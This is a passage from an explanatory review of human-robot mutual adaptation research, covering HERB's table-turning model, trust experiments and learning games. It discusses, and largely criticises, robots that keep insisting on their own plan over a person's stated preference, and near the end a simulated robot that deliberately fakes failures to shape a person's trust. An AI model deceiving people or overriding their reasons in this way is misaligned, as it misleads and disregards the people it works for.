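At step 3, the person and HERB each give way to the other. The person turns clockwise, HERB turns anticlockwise, and the table still doesn't move. At step 4, the person goes back to turning anticlockwise, as they wanted all along. With k = 1, HERB compares this turn only with step 3 and infers that the person has just adopted its mode. With k = 3, it compares the turn with all three earlier steps, in which the person mostly turned anticlockwise and HERB mostly turned clockwise, so it counts step 4 as a refusal.

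Under the update rule above, the mean estimate of α is 0.5 after step 3. Step 4 raises it to 0.58 with a memory of one step and lowers it to 0.43 with a memory of three. The shorter memory therefore makes HERB more likely to insist on its plan with someone who has just shown that they want their own way.

Nikolaidis and colleagues used k = 3 in the main experiment because it described people's behaviour in this task accurately. They later found that k = 1 was enough when people steered a robot arm with a joystick, because most people who changed their minds were reacting to the robot's latest move. So a designer probably has to choose k for each task, and a poor choice can make the robot interpret its observations as the opposite of what they mean.

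### The experiment with 69 people

Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid them $0.50 each. Nobody touched a table. Participants clicked a button to choose a direction and then either watched a video of the table turning or read a message saying that they and the robot had tried to turn it in different directions. The analysis covers 69 people, each of whom worked with one version of HERB:

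- The fixed robot always turned clockwise, so a participant could finish only by doing the same.
- The adaptive robot estimated α and followed the MOMDP policy.
- The cross-trained robot turned clockwise in the first round, swapped roles with the participant in the second, and then carried out the task with what it had learned.

Participants did the task twice with the fixed and adaptive robots. All had said beforehand that they preferred the anticlockwise way. In the final round, 57% of those with the adaptive robot finished clockwise, compared with 26% of those with the cross-trained robot (p = 0.036).

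The percentages and the test result correspond to 13 of 23 people switching in the adaptive group and 6 of 23 in the cross-training group. If one person fewer had switched in the adaptive group, p would have been 0.07, so the comparison with cross-training is not very reliable. The 57% figure looks more reliable, because the later version of the task, with new participants, gave 60%.

Everyone switched with the fixed robot. If the aim were only to get people to turn the table clockwise, a designer would choose the fixed robot, so the case for the adaptive one depends on what people thought of it. Participants agreed more strongly that HERB was trustworthy when it adapted than when it was fixed (p = 0.048). Their ratings of satisfaction and of how well they and the robot collaborated were not reliably higher. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a short session with buttons on a screen was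 too little to affect satisfaction. Such a session also gave participants little basis for judging trustworthiness.

Participants' comments help explain the difference in trust. One participant who had wanted to turn the other way called the fixed robot "stubborn", and 20% of the fixed group suggested that someone had designed or programmed it badly. In the adaptive group, 26% noticed that the robot had adjusted to them. People who gave way easily tended to make excuses for HERB, whichever version they worked with, for example by supposing that it couldn't move backwards. With the fixed robot, trust seemed to be higher among people who gave way more readily, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.091).

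Nikolaidis and colleagues compared their robot with cross-training using a non-inferiority test, to check whether people rated it more than half a point lower on a five-point scale. After correcting for testing several ratings at once, they could rule out a drop that large in trustworthiness, the quality of the robot's actions and the quality of the collaboration. The results for the robot's intelligence and for satisfaction with its performance were no longer significant after the correction. On the first three ratings, then, people scored a robot that pushed for its own plan about as highly as one that had learned theirs.

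However, cross-training is meant to adapt to the person, so a low rate of switching means it worked as intended. In earlier work with a real robot, it reduced the time people spent waiting and let the two partners move at the same time more often, but the table experiment measured neither. Cross-training also needs only a rough starting guess at the reward, which it corrects during the role swap, while BAM needs the designer to provide a list of modes and a score for each.

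### A better plan by assumption

Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that clockwise was the better direction, which is reasonable for a robot with a forward-facing sensor. But each round ended when the table reached one of the two orientations, so no round tested whether HERB could find the door. The experiment measured how many people switched to the plan that the designers had scored higher, but not how much switching improved the pair's performance.

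The researchers also partly created the participants' preference. To encourage people to prefer the anticlockwise finish, they told them that the table started off turned slightly anticlockwise, which made that finish look closer. They then excluded anyone who still preferred clockwise. The exclusion makes sense, since a person who already agrees with the robot can't show whether they would give way to it, but it means that the 57% applies only to people who disagreed. Their preference was also only a few minutes old and rested on a small saving of effort, so people would probably be slower to abandon a way of working that they had used for years.

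The robot-arm experiment in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* separates people's willingness to follow the robot from the quality of its plan. Nikolaidis and colleagues asked 51 people to clear two bottles off a table by steering the arm with a joystick. Each person said which bottle they wanted the arm to pick up first, and the researchers then made the *other* bottle the robot's goal, to imitate situations where one bottle is, say, too heavy or hard to grip. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the robot's choice was "better" only because the participant hadn't chosen it.

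People followed the robot's plan about as often as they had with the table. With an adaptive robot, 9 of 16 moved the arm to the robot's bottle in the last of three rounds, and 12 of 16 did so at least once. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. When the robot only helped people reach the bottle they wanted, 2 of 17 switched. People will often go along with a robot even when its plan has no advantage, so a high rate of switching isn't evidence that the plan is good.

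Participants also trusted the adaptive arm more than one that always went for its own bottle (p = 0.010). This supports the table-carrying result, with people who were in the room with a robot. But the researchers had told people in the adaptive and helping groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't mention warning the group whose robot never yielded, so the warning could account for some of the difference in trust.

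### What people mean when they switch

A person can turn the table clockwise without thinking that clockwise is better. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues had HERB speak when a participant kept disagreeing, and found that the wording made a large difference.

| What HERB could say | Share who switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
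| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 94% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The main experiment had 151 participants and tested silence, the "I think" sentence and the instruction. Two follow-ups, with 52 people each, tested the other sentences. Some people in every group switched after a single disagreement and never heard HERB speak.

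The instruction to turn the table clockwise gives no reason, yet everyone in that group switched, and their trust in HERB was equivalent to that of people who worked with the silent robot. Some came up with their own reasons, such as that turning this way was easier for the robot. The two sentences about knowing the best way claim that the robot's plan is better. Many people didn't believe them, though most people in these groups still switched. One participant said that HERB was wrong and that this had reduced their trust.

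The sentence about the camera worked better than "I think I know the best way" (p = 0.024), and it is the only one that gives people information they can use to judge the plan. One participant said they had preferred the other direction before they knew about the camera. This person seems to have come to agree with the robot. Their objective, getting the table out with little trouble, presumably stayed the same, but their belief about what HERB could see changed. BAM would record the same switch for someone who merely obeyed.

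BAM lets people copy the robot's plan but not learn why it might be better, so it can't predict what they would do in a room where the camera doesn't matter. Someone who understood about the camera would go back to turning the table whichever way was easier, while someone who had learned to obey might keep turning it clockwise. (Nikolaidis and colleagues developed a different model for people who gradually discover what a robot can do.)

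### Guiding and complying

Nikolaidis and colleagues argue that robots increasingly have information that people lack, and that a robot should use it as an equal partner would, instead of always doing what the person prefers. New users often have the wrong idea of what a robot can do. A robot that perfectly learns and follows their preference builds that mistake into the plan, but one that overrides them may lose their trust. A robot that estimates α can improve the plan with people who will adapt, and go along with the others after a couple of wasted turns.

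This argument is a good one when the task's scores can be checked beforehand. Nikolaidis and colleagues mention the assembly of aircraft spars, where tolerances and completion times are fixed in advance but each mechanic can choose the order of the steps. If one order is faster and just as accurate, a robot that leads willing mechanics towards it helps them, or at least their employer.

The argument for complying is that the person may know something the robot doesn't. Suppose someone turns the table anticlockwise because the other direction hurts their shoulder. In BAM, a refusal changes only the robot's estimate of α, not the scores the designer set for the two plans. HERB would therefore interpret the person's refusal as a lack of adaptability. If they gave way once out of politeness, at their first opportunity, HERB's estimate of their α would rise to 0.75, and it would keep turning the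 table in the direction that hurts.

In the toy decision, the best choice depends heavily on whether the designer's scores are correct. Suppose the robot's way is worth 10 if they are correct but only 4 if the person has a good reason to avoid it, while the person's way is worth 7 in either case. After one refusal, insisting is the better choice only if HERB is at least 91% confident that the scores are correct. But the refusal might be a sign that the person has a good reason, so it should lower that confidence. A robot that reasoned like this would give in sooner than HERB does, particularly with a person who had done the job before. Nikolaidis and colleagues say that combining their method with one that learns the person's reward would be interesting, and leave it to future work.

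A designer can also make the robot more deferential by penalizing it for each step on which it disagrees with the person. For the robot arm, Nikolaidis and colleagues set the rewards at 11 and 10 and the penalty at 0.32. In simulations, the arm ignored the person completely when the penalty was any smaller. At 0.45 or more, it nearly always ended up at the person's bottle, even when the simulated person was quite willing to switch. Nikolaidis and colleagues call the policy particularly sensitive to the penalty and suggest varying it during the task or modelling trust directly.

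Telling people about the camera avoids much of the difficulty. It got 94% of them to switch, and it left the decision with someone who now had the relevant facts, possibly including some that HERB didn't have. Nikolaidis and colleagues give several reasons why a robot can't always rely on speech. Factories are often too noisy, someone has to write a suitable sentence for each situation or give the robot enough understanding of the task to produce one, and speech may lead people to overestimate what the robot can physically do. These are good reasons for a robot to be able to work without speech, but they don't justify withholding information about the camera when one sentence would be enough to explain it.

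How far a robot should press its plan also depends on what happens if the plan is wrong. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a review of systems that keep a virtual model of a worker and adjust machines to suit that worker, recommends that machines make low-risk, reversible adjustments automatically but ask for human confirmation when a decision has serious consequences. Turning a table is easy to reverse, and a person who dislikes the result loses only about a minute.

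But Nikolaidis and colleagues have wider uses in mind, such as a robot at home that nudges its owner to take breaks and sleep more. A designer can't score a person's evenings in advance as confidently as the robot's camera view of a door, and some people have good reasons for staying up late. If the robot used BAM, it would count each late night as a refusal and each early one as a reason to keep pressing, and it would never learn the person's reasons.

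## Repeating the task: whether willingness to adapt is a stable trait

HERB treats a person's adaptability, α, as a constant, which may be good enough for a job that lasts a few turns. When a robot works with the same person every day, it matters whether someone who refuses to adapt on Monday is likely to refuse again on Tuesday. The robot can estimate α once and reuse the estimate if α is a stable trait. But if α depends on what the person expects the robot to do, the robot may change α every time it insists or gives way.

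### Four rounds with the same table

Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 new participants do the table task in two parts of two rounds each. All of them worked with the adaptive version of HERB and initially preferred turning the table anticlockwise. Between the two parts, the researchers reset HERB's estimate of α, so it began the second part by pressing for clockwise turns again, as it would with a new partner. Before the first round and after every round, participants rated how trustworthy HERB was and how confident they were that they could complete the task.

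In the first part, 47% of participants (20 of 43) switched to HERB's way. Participants' ratings of trust and self-confidence from before the first round predicted fairly well who would switch. Each extra point of trust on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by about 4.6, and each extra point of self-confidence divided them by about 5. Together, the ratings classified 74% of participants correctly, compared with 53% for guessing that everyone would refuse.

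Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that if HERB gave way to the people who refused to switch, they would trust it more and so be more willing to follow it later. Their trust did rise (p < 0.001), but only 3 of the 23 (13%) switched in the second part. All 20 who had switched in the first part kept to HERB's way, so the share of people following HERB rose from 47% to 53%, which was not significant (p = 0.52). That test treats the two parts as if different people had done them, but a test that compares each person with themselves also finds no significant change (p = 0.25).

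This is weaker evidence for a constant α than it appears. The 20 who switched contribute nothing to it, because they began the second part already turning clockwise, the same way as HERB, so nobody had to give way. The 23 who refused did face the same choice again, but by then they had seen that refusing worked.

According to the researchers, these people had finished the task their own way and were confident that the same turns would work again. Their self-confidence rose (p = 0.033). In the first part, trust and self-confidence had almost equal and opposite effects, so a one-point rise in both would roughly cancel out. People may also have come to trust HERB to give way, and that kind of trust would give them no reason to follow it.

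### Meeting the same robot in a hallway

A second task avoids the problem with the participants who had already switched. In this task, a person and HERB have to pass each other in a hallway, and each picks a side. The researchers asked participants which side they preferred and then gave HERB the same preference, so the two always began by blocking each other and every participant had to make a new decision about whether to give way.

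One group of 65 people did only the hallway task. Another 58 did two rounds with the table first, and HERB then began the hallway task with its initial estimate of α. The published percentages and test statistics for the second group correspond to 34 people who gave way with the table and 24 who refused.

| Before the hallway | People | Gave way in the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Had not met HERB | 65 | 48% |
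| Gave way to HERB with the table | 34 | 50% |
| Refused, and HERB gave way | 24 | 21% |

Among people who refused in the first task, 79% refused again in the second, but only half of those who gave way did so again. Behaviour in the first task predicted behaviour in the second (p = 0.028), but it explained only about 12% of the variation. In the four-round experiment, the two ratings people gave before it began explained 36%. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ, but if α were a stable trait, people's behaviour with the same robot a few minutes earlier should probably predict their choices better than opinions they gave before meeting it.

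Participants' explanations suggest that some of them had learned how HERB behaves. One had seen in the table task that HERB would eventually move the other way, "so I stood my ground". Another expected HERB to switch because it had switched last time. People who gave way with the table had no such experience, because they never saw HERB change its plan. Eight of the 17 who gave way in both tasks said they did so because of what HERB did. Five of the 17 who gave way only with the table cited the rule that people should walk on the right, which has no equivalent when turning a table. They said that they were on the correct side of the hallway and that HERB would eventually move.

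Some people seem to have learned to resist because HERB gave in to them. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people become less adaptable as they come to believe the robot is more adaptable, but they leave testing this to future work. Their data can't settle the question, because HERB gave in to exactly the people who refused, and someone stubborn by nature would also refuse in both tasks and see HERB give in. People also explained their refusals only afterward, and they may have preferred giving a shrewd reason to admitting they were stubborn.

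The group that did only the hallway task provides a partial check. If a fixed trait determined who gives way, doing the table task first would make no difference, and about 48% of this group should have given way. In fact, 22 of the 58 (38%) did. Learning would produce a difference in this direction, but with groups of this size, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.27).

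### What giving in costs a robot that comes back tomorrow

Whether people learn from HERB's behaviour affects how long HERB should insist. In the toy decision about the table, HERB's way was worth 10 and the person's way 7. HERB gave in after two refusals because insisting once more was worth only 6.90.

That calculation leaves out the next task. Suppose that seeing HERB give in caused the whole difference between 48% and 21% in the table above, and that the next task has the same payoffs. Giving in now would then lower the expected value of the next task by 0.27 × 3, or about 0.8. If HERB insists for one more step, there is a 17% chance that the person switches and never sees it give in. That chance adds about 0.14 to the expected value of the next task, which is more than the 0.10 HERB loses by insisting, so HERB should insist.

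If some of the 24 would have refused anyway, the real effect must be smaller, and if α is a fixed trait, there is no effect. But a robot that takes the next task into account will be harder to refuse, including for the person whose shoulder hurts when the table turns clockwise.

### Estimating α when the goal is hidden too

When a person turns a table the other way, the robot can see that they disagree. Disagreement was harder to detect in the joystick experiment with the two bottles. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, changed the model in two ways to handle this. ("Shared autonomy" means that a person steers a robot while the robot adds its own corrections.)

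The first change is to the reward, which now penalizes the robot arm for disagreeing with the person. Two people pushing a table in opposite directions make no progress, so a robot rewarded for finishing has a reason to give way. With a joystick, only the robot moves anything, so the researchers added the penalty because a robot rewarded only for reaching the better bottle would ignore the person.

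The second change is that the robot has to infer the person's goal as well as α. Someone pushing the joystick forward could be aiming for either bottle, and people sometimes overshoot or push the wrong way. So the robot keeps a probability for each combination of five values of α and two goals. With 52 visible states, that makes 520 states.

The model also allows for the person's uncertainty about the robot. At each step, a person heading for one bottle switches to the other with probability

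α · P(the person thinks the robot is heading for the other bottle)

If α is 0.75 and the arm moves straight ahead between the bottles, the person might think there is a 0.5 probability that the robot is aiming for the other bottle, and they then switch with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. A person who doesn't switch here may not know the robot's goal, so the robot should lower its estimate of α by less than it would after a clear disagreement.

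The final result can also be misleading. Simulated people with an α of 0 sometimes ended up at the robot's bottle. They had pushed forward for the first few steps, and by the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn, the arm was so close to that bottle that it carried on.

The experiment's three rounds provide a little evidence about whether willingness to adapt is stable. Of the 12 people who followed the adaptive robot's choice at least once, three had gone back to their own bottle by the last round, whereas none of the 20 who switched in the four-round table experiment went back. A constant α could explain this, since someone with an α of 0.5 will follow the robot only some of the time. The three may also have learned that the arm would switch to their choice if they insisted, but they are too few to show which explanation is right.

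### Asking out loud

The equations for the robot arm include a rule for how α changes from one step to the next, but the researchers kept α constant. Nikolaidis and colleagues used this rule in the study where HERB could speak. They compared instructions, which tell the person what to do, with statements about why HERB was acting as it was, and modelled the two differently.

For instructions, they gave each person a second number, compliance (c), which is the probability of switching after HERB asks them to. They estimated both numbers by counting:

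α = switches ÷ silent disagreements

c = switches ÷ spoken instructions

Most people followed an instruction immediately. In the main experiment, 100% switched with the instruction, compared with 60% with silence, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Saying "I think I know the best way" produced a gain over silence that was not significant, and the further gain from dropping "I think" was not significant either.

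The effect of the instruction is hard to explain if α measures a general willingness to adapt. Presumably about 40% of the instruction group would have insisted on their own way with a silent robot, yet none of them did when HERB could ask. Some people with a low α may be willing to cooperate but not realise that when the table won't turn, HERB is trying to go the other way.

The researchers assumed that HERB's statements change α itself. They estimated each person's α in a silent first round. In the second round, HERB began by saying that it knew the best way, then aimed for the opposite of the result they had just reached. People whose α had been 0.5 or more became very adaptable, while some with low values still refused to adapt. But the researchers describe no comparison group whose second round was also silent, so some of the change may have come from having done the task before. They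 also say that repeated tasks will need a model of how people learn, since someone might change their mind after watching HERB fail to find the door.

### The same drivers with three robot cars

A 2026 experiment comes closer to separating a trait from learning, because each person met several robots that behaved differently. Mun and colleagues had 30 people drive in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals while a robot car repeatedly tried to merge in front of them. Each person faced 20 merges by each of three versions of the car, and the researchers balanced the order of the versions. One version gave way predictably, one was deliberately hard to predict, and the third switched between these two styles depending on how recent merges had gone.

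Drivers pushed further ahead over the 20 merges with the predictable car, but made less progress throughout with the other two. The same people drove against all three, so a fixed trait can't explain the difference. Practice is also a poor explanation, because it should have helped drivers against every version. Part of the difference may be immediate, since a car that takes the gap leaves the driver less road, whatever the driver believes about the car. The increase over the 20 merges is better evidence that people learned from the car's earlier behavior. Sagheb and colleagues found a similar loss of influence in longer experiments.

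Drivers also trusted the predictable car most, giving it a median rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 2 for the unpredictable car and 3 for the one that switched. Like the people who refused to adapt to HERB, drivers could trust a robot without giving way to it.

The driving results don't establish that beliefs caused the change. Mun and colleagues didn't measure drivers' beliefs about the car directly, but estimated them from the driving and the positions of the cars. Behaviour can also differ when beliefs are the same, because someone who knows that a robot will give way still has to decide whether to take advantage of it. The NOMIS Foundation summarises nine experiments with economic games in which people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but exploited the AI partners more.

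### When patience runs out

Another possibility is that willingness to follow declines within a single task. In the bounded-memory model, someone with an α of 0.25 who has refused five times is as likely to switch on the next step as they were on the first. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, assume instead that disagreement makes people more stubborn:

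stubbornness = s₀ · exp(g / η)

Here s₀ is the person's stubbornness at the start, g is the discomfort they have built up so far, and η measures their tolerance. At each step, g grows by the probability that the robot is heading away from the route they would choose. Once stubbornness exceeds 1, the robot follows the person for the rest of the task.

For example, suppose s₀ is 0.5 and the robot is certain to go against the person's wishes at every step. A sensitive person with an η of 5 takes over after 4 steps, and a tolerant one with an η of 15 takes over after 11. The researchers estimated η for 20 people, who didn't carry anything themselves but watched videos of a robot leading the way and said when they would stop following it. This measured how long people said they would wait, but didn't test whether stubbornness grows according to the formula.

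In this model, the fixed personal trait is now tolerance (η), and willingness to follow varies with what the robot has done. The model also shows how someone might end up taking the robot's route without being adaptable. In one simulation, the robot led a person towards its own route, and by the time the person became stubborn enough to take over, that route was the best one from where they stood. An observer who recorded only the final route would conclude that the person had adapted.

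Two other recent studies also suggest that the situation matters, though neither measured α. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), how often people yielded to a real vehicle varied with the strategic situation, as a game-theoretic model predicted. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) found that people's trust seemed to depend more on how the interaction went than on their general dispositions. That study had only 29 participants, and the researchers did not correct for testing many correlations.

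### A trait, a belief or a habit

This evidence suggests that α summarises how readily a person gives way to a particular robot, in a particular task, after what they have already seen it do. There may well be a stable trait underneath, since people who refused once mostly refused again, but it explains little of what happened in the hallway. A person's willingness may shift even if the robot never changes. Hata and colleagues found that the blind museum visitors' early behaviour with the guide robot did not always match their later preferences.

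To separate the trait from the effect of HERB's past behaviour, researchers would need to vary whether people who refuse see HERB give in. For each person who refuses twice in the table task, they could randomly choose whether HERB gives in or keeps insisting until the person switches. Everyone would then meet the same adaptive HERB in the hallway. If α is a trait, both groups should refuse equally often there. If people learn from what HERB did, those who saw it give in should refuse more often. The experiment with 69 people included a HERB that never gave in, but its participants did not do a second task.

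A difference between the groups could still come from a belief about HERB or from a habit of refusing. To distinguish the two, the researchers could tell half of the people in each group, just before the hallway task, that this robot cannot change sides. People who had refused because they expected HERB to move should then give way at once, while people acting from habit should refuse at least a few more times.

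## Clearing a table: a person who discovers what the robot can do

In the bounded-memory model, a person who adapts switches to the robot's whole plan. But someone who watches a robot drop something may change only one action, for example by moving a bin out of the robot's way. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) modelled this partial adaptation, in which people act differently because they have learned what the robot can and can't do.

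A person and a robot clear the same table several times. The person puts two cups in a blue bin, and the robot puts two bottles of water in a red one. The robot has two weaknesses that the person doesn't know about. It doesn't know where a third, green bin is, so it may push that bin while reaching for a bottle and knock the blue bin off the table with the cups inside. It also can't lift the farther bottle when it's full, because its motors aren't strong enough at that distance. The person can prevent the first problem by moving a bin and the second by emptying the bottle.

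Both sides receive the same reward, which is the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round:

| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the far bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A failed lift scores 0 for the whole round, even if the cups are safely in their bin.

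In each round, the robot moves first and the person makes their best response, the action with the highest payoff given what the robot did. They choose it using their own payoff table, which is wrong at the start because they think that clearing the cups is enough, whatever the robot does. Each time the robot acts, the person has probability α of learning the true payoffs in that action's row of the table. They learn nothing when the robot stands still. In the table-carrying model, α was the probability of giving way to the robot. Here, a person with a high α is likely to learn from the robot's actions but may not be willing to defer to it.

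### Why an early failure can pay

Suppose there are three rounds, α is 0.9, and the person learns from each round only after it has ended. If the robot tries to pick up both bottles every time, it fails in round 1 and the pair scores 0. The probability that the person has learned to empty the bottle by round 2 is 0.9, so the expected reward in that round is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A person who didn't learn from round 1 can still learn from round 2, which raises the probability to 0.99 and the expected reward in round 3 to 3.96.

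A robot could instead assume that one lesson teaches the person the whole table. It would then start with the near bottle, which scores 1 rather than 0, and expect the person to empty the far bottle in round 2. But the person has only seen the blue bin fall off the table, so they have no reason to empty anything.

| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bottles every time | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
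| Near bottle every time | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Near bottle, then both twice: what the robot expects | 1 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 8.56 |
| Near bottle, then both twice: what happens if people learn row by row | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The robot that expected the most does worse than one that never moves. It still has to fail at the far bottle, but a round later, when there is less time left to benefit from the failure.

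The deliberate failure loses 2 points in round 1 compared with doing nothing, but recovers them in later rounds. With only two rounds, the ranking reverses, and doing nothing scores 4, the near bottle 3.8 and both bottles 3.6.

### What the robot can find out about the person's learning

Nikolaidis and colleagues studied three versions of the game. In one, the person learns right after the robot moves but before making their own move, so the robot can tell from that round's reward whether they learned. The first attempt at both bottles can then succeed, which raises the expected total to 11.56. In another version, the person learns only after the round, but the robot can find out whether they learned before the next one, for example by asking. In the hardest version, the robot has to repeat an action and watch how the person responds.

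In that last version, the robot has to track, for each row, whether the person hasn't learned it, may have learned it, or has definitely learned it. With m robot actions, there are 3^m possible states, which is 27 for three actions and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The time needed to find the best plan grows exponentially with m.

The other two versions are much easier, because Nikolaidis and colleagues proved that once the person has learned a row, the robot should spend every remaining round repeating the best action the person has learned. Suppose the robot instead planned to repeat the near-bottle action for a while and then teach the person about both bottles. If that lesson is worthwhile later, it would have been worth more earlier, when the robot had more rounds left to benefit from it, so the robot should have taught it first.

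Planning therefore takes little computation, because each action the robot could try has two possible outcomes. If the person learns the row, the rest of the game is worth that row's best payoff times the number of rounds left. If they don't, the robot faces the same problem with one round fewer. The computation grows with the number of actions times the number of rounds, so twenty actions over ten rounds need about 200 comparisons.

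The rule depends on the person starting with no rows learned. If they already know about the bins and ten rounds remain, staying with the near bottle is worth 30, while trying both bottles once, and going back to the near one if the lesson fails, is worth about 35.

In the three-round task, being able to ask raises the expected total only from 7.56 to 7.60. The gain comes from the one in ten people who miss the first lesson. With them, the robot can stand still for the last two rounds.

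### The experiment with 60 people

Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 60 people on a university campus to clear the table three times. Some worked with a robot that assumed people learn row by row, and the others with one that assumed a single lesson teaches everything. In two of the four conditions, the experimenter asked after each round what the participant would do if the robot repeated its action, and entered into the robot's program whether the participant had learned.

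The row-by-row robot earned 42% more on average when it couldn't find out what people had learned, and 52% more when it could. The robot's assumption affected earnings far more than chance would explain (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001). Whether the robot could find out what people had learned made no significant difference, which fits the tiny gain calculated above.

The model would have predicted a gap of 64% in the first case. Part of the difference came from people who emptied the bottle for their own reasons. Among the 10 people whose robot expected one lesson to be enough, 6 left the far bottle full in round 2. Two of the other 4 said they emptied it because there was enough time. In the row-by-row group, 3 of 11 gave the same reason for emptying it in round 1, before they saw the robot fail.

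In round 2, 73% of that group (8 of 11) emptied the bottle, compared with the 90% the model predicted. By round 3, everyone did. With an α of 0.73, trying both bottles is still the best plan, but its expected total falls to 6.63, not much above the 6 for doing nothing. The real rate of learning may have been even lower. If the three people who emptied the bottle in round 1 did so again in round 2, only 5 of the 8 who saw a failure had learned from it. That is 63%, almost exactly the rate at which the deliberate failure stops being worthwhile, though eight people are too few to estimate the learning rate well.

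The experimenter also told participants that the robot had failed and that its motors had exceeded their torque limits, and briefly explained how torque depends on distance and force. So the experiment doesn't show how many people would have learned from the failure alone. It's also unclear why nobody explained the limit before round 1. If 63% of people acted on such a warning in every round, and the rest never learned anything, the pair would still average 7.56, as much as the model predicts for the deliberate failure.

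Nikolaidis and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly generated payoff tables, in which the robot that assumed row-by-row learning did better over a wide range of game lengths. Its advantage shrank in very long games, where people eventually learn the payoffs whatever the robot assumes. The simulated people did learn row by row, so these results show how useful the assumption is when it is correct, but can't show whether real people learn that way.

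### An objective that only seems to change

In the equations, the person's reward function changes, and Nikolaidis and colleagues also write in their later summary that people may change their reward function to match the robot's. But the participants' goal presumably stayed the same, since the experimenter had asked them to get as many objects into the bins as possible. A person's payoff table combines that goal with a prediction of what the robot will manage to do, and only the prediction changed. The participants were learning about the robot, not about their own preferences as someone does when they discover a taste for thrillers.

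If a person leaves a bottle full once and then empties it twice, a robot that doesn't model beliefs might infer that they have come to like emptying bottles. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) simulated a similar case in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*. A person steers a robot arm to put an object in one of three trays, without noticing that only one has room. The robot guides them towards that tray, and in the model their goal changes. Tian and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the person's reward could be treated as fixed, with only their subgoals changing, but add that robots will often fail to represent the difference.

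The difference matters when the robot changes. If it gets stronger motors, a person who emptied the bottle because the robot was weak will stop doing so. But a robot that had inferred that the person likes empty bottles might start emptying them itself.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, offer a way to keep goals and beliefs apart when people choose between short clips of behaviour. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. They therefore prefer a clip in which it moves left. A method that assumes the person understands the grid will infer that they want something at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip the score

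r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here r is the reward for each step, and V is the person's estimate, which may be wrong, of the reward after the clip ends. If the robot fits r and V separately, the mistake about the grid ends up in V and leaves r correct. In the clearing task, most of an empty bottle's value would likewise belong in V.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that r then captures the person's actual preferences, provided that the person makes every choice with the same expectations about the future. The participants at the table changed their expectations between rounds, so a robot would presumably have to re-estimate V each time they learned something, while keeping r the same.

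### What the robot has to know

The game assumes that the robot knows the true payoffs. This is slightly odd in the clearing task, because the robot's payoff table includes the damage from hitting the green bin even though the robot doesn't know where the bin is. The researchers who wrote the table supplied that information. They defend the assumption by pointing to security games, where experts have specified both sides' rewards with good results.

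Experts can measure a motor's limits, but they are less likely to know how much a person minds emptying a bottle. The payoff table subtracts nothing for that effort. Suppose it cancels out the value of one cleared object. Trying both bottles is then worth at most 3 in a round and 5.67 over the game, less than the 6.78 for the near bottle. A robot using the original table would still fail on purpose to teach people to empty bottles, even though doing so isn't worth the effort.

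Like HERB in the sore shoulder example, the robot would misunderstand anyone who left the bottle full because they wanted to drink the water, and it might well try the lift again. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) found that a robot can reduce the harm from a badly specified reward by treating human guidance as evidence about its true reward.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also assume that people never forget a row they have learned. This is reasonable for three rounds in one session, but less so for a robot that someone uses once a month. If people who know about the bottle have a 20% chance of forgetting between rounds, the total for trying both bottles falls to 5.99, which is no better than doing nothing. In a longer game, trying both bottles would be worthwhile again, because people who forgot about the bottle would relearn it from each new failure.

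What people remember about a robot can also go out of date. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot may improve while its user still believes what they learned in the first session, or wear out while the user grows more confident. The game doesn't include such changes, so a row that was true once stays true.

### When a robot may fail on purpose

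The robot at the table attempted a lift that it couldn't do. Nobody got hurt, the pair lost one round, and people learned what the robot couldn't lift. An accidental failure later might have done more harm, so there is a reasonable case for showing people the limit early.

The case is weaker when the robot fakes a failure. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, simulated a robot with a 90% chance of dropping a wine glass. It first reaches for a can of fish to see whether the person steps in. If they don't, it infers that they trust it too much and deliberately fails to pick up plastic bottles. By the time it reaches for the glass, the person is worried enough to take over. This policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust.

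The robot teaches the person something true about the glass by misleading them about the bottles. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect a robot to deceive them, but that may change once people find out that it does. The robot had few alternatives. It couldn't speak to ask the person to take the glass, and it couldn't leave the glass alone because the task required it to reach for every object in turn. Faking failures became the best policy after the researchers cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Their experiments with people used a robot that always succeeded, so they don't show how people would react to faked failures.

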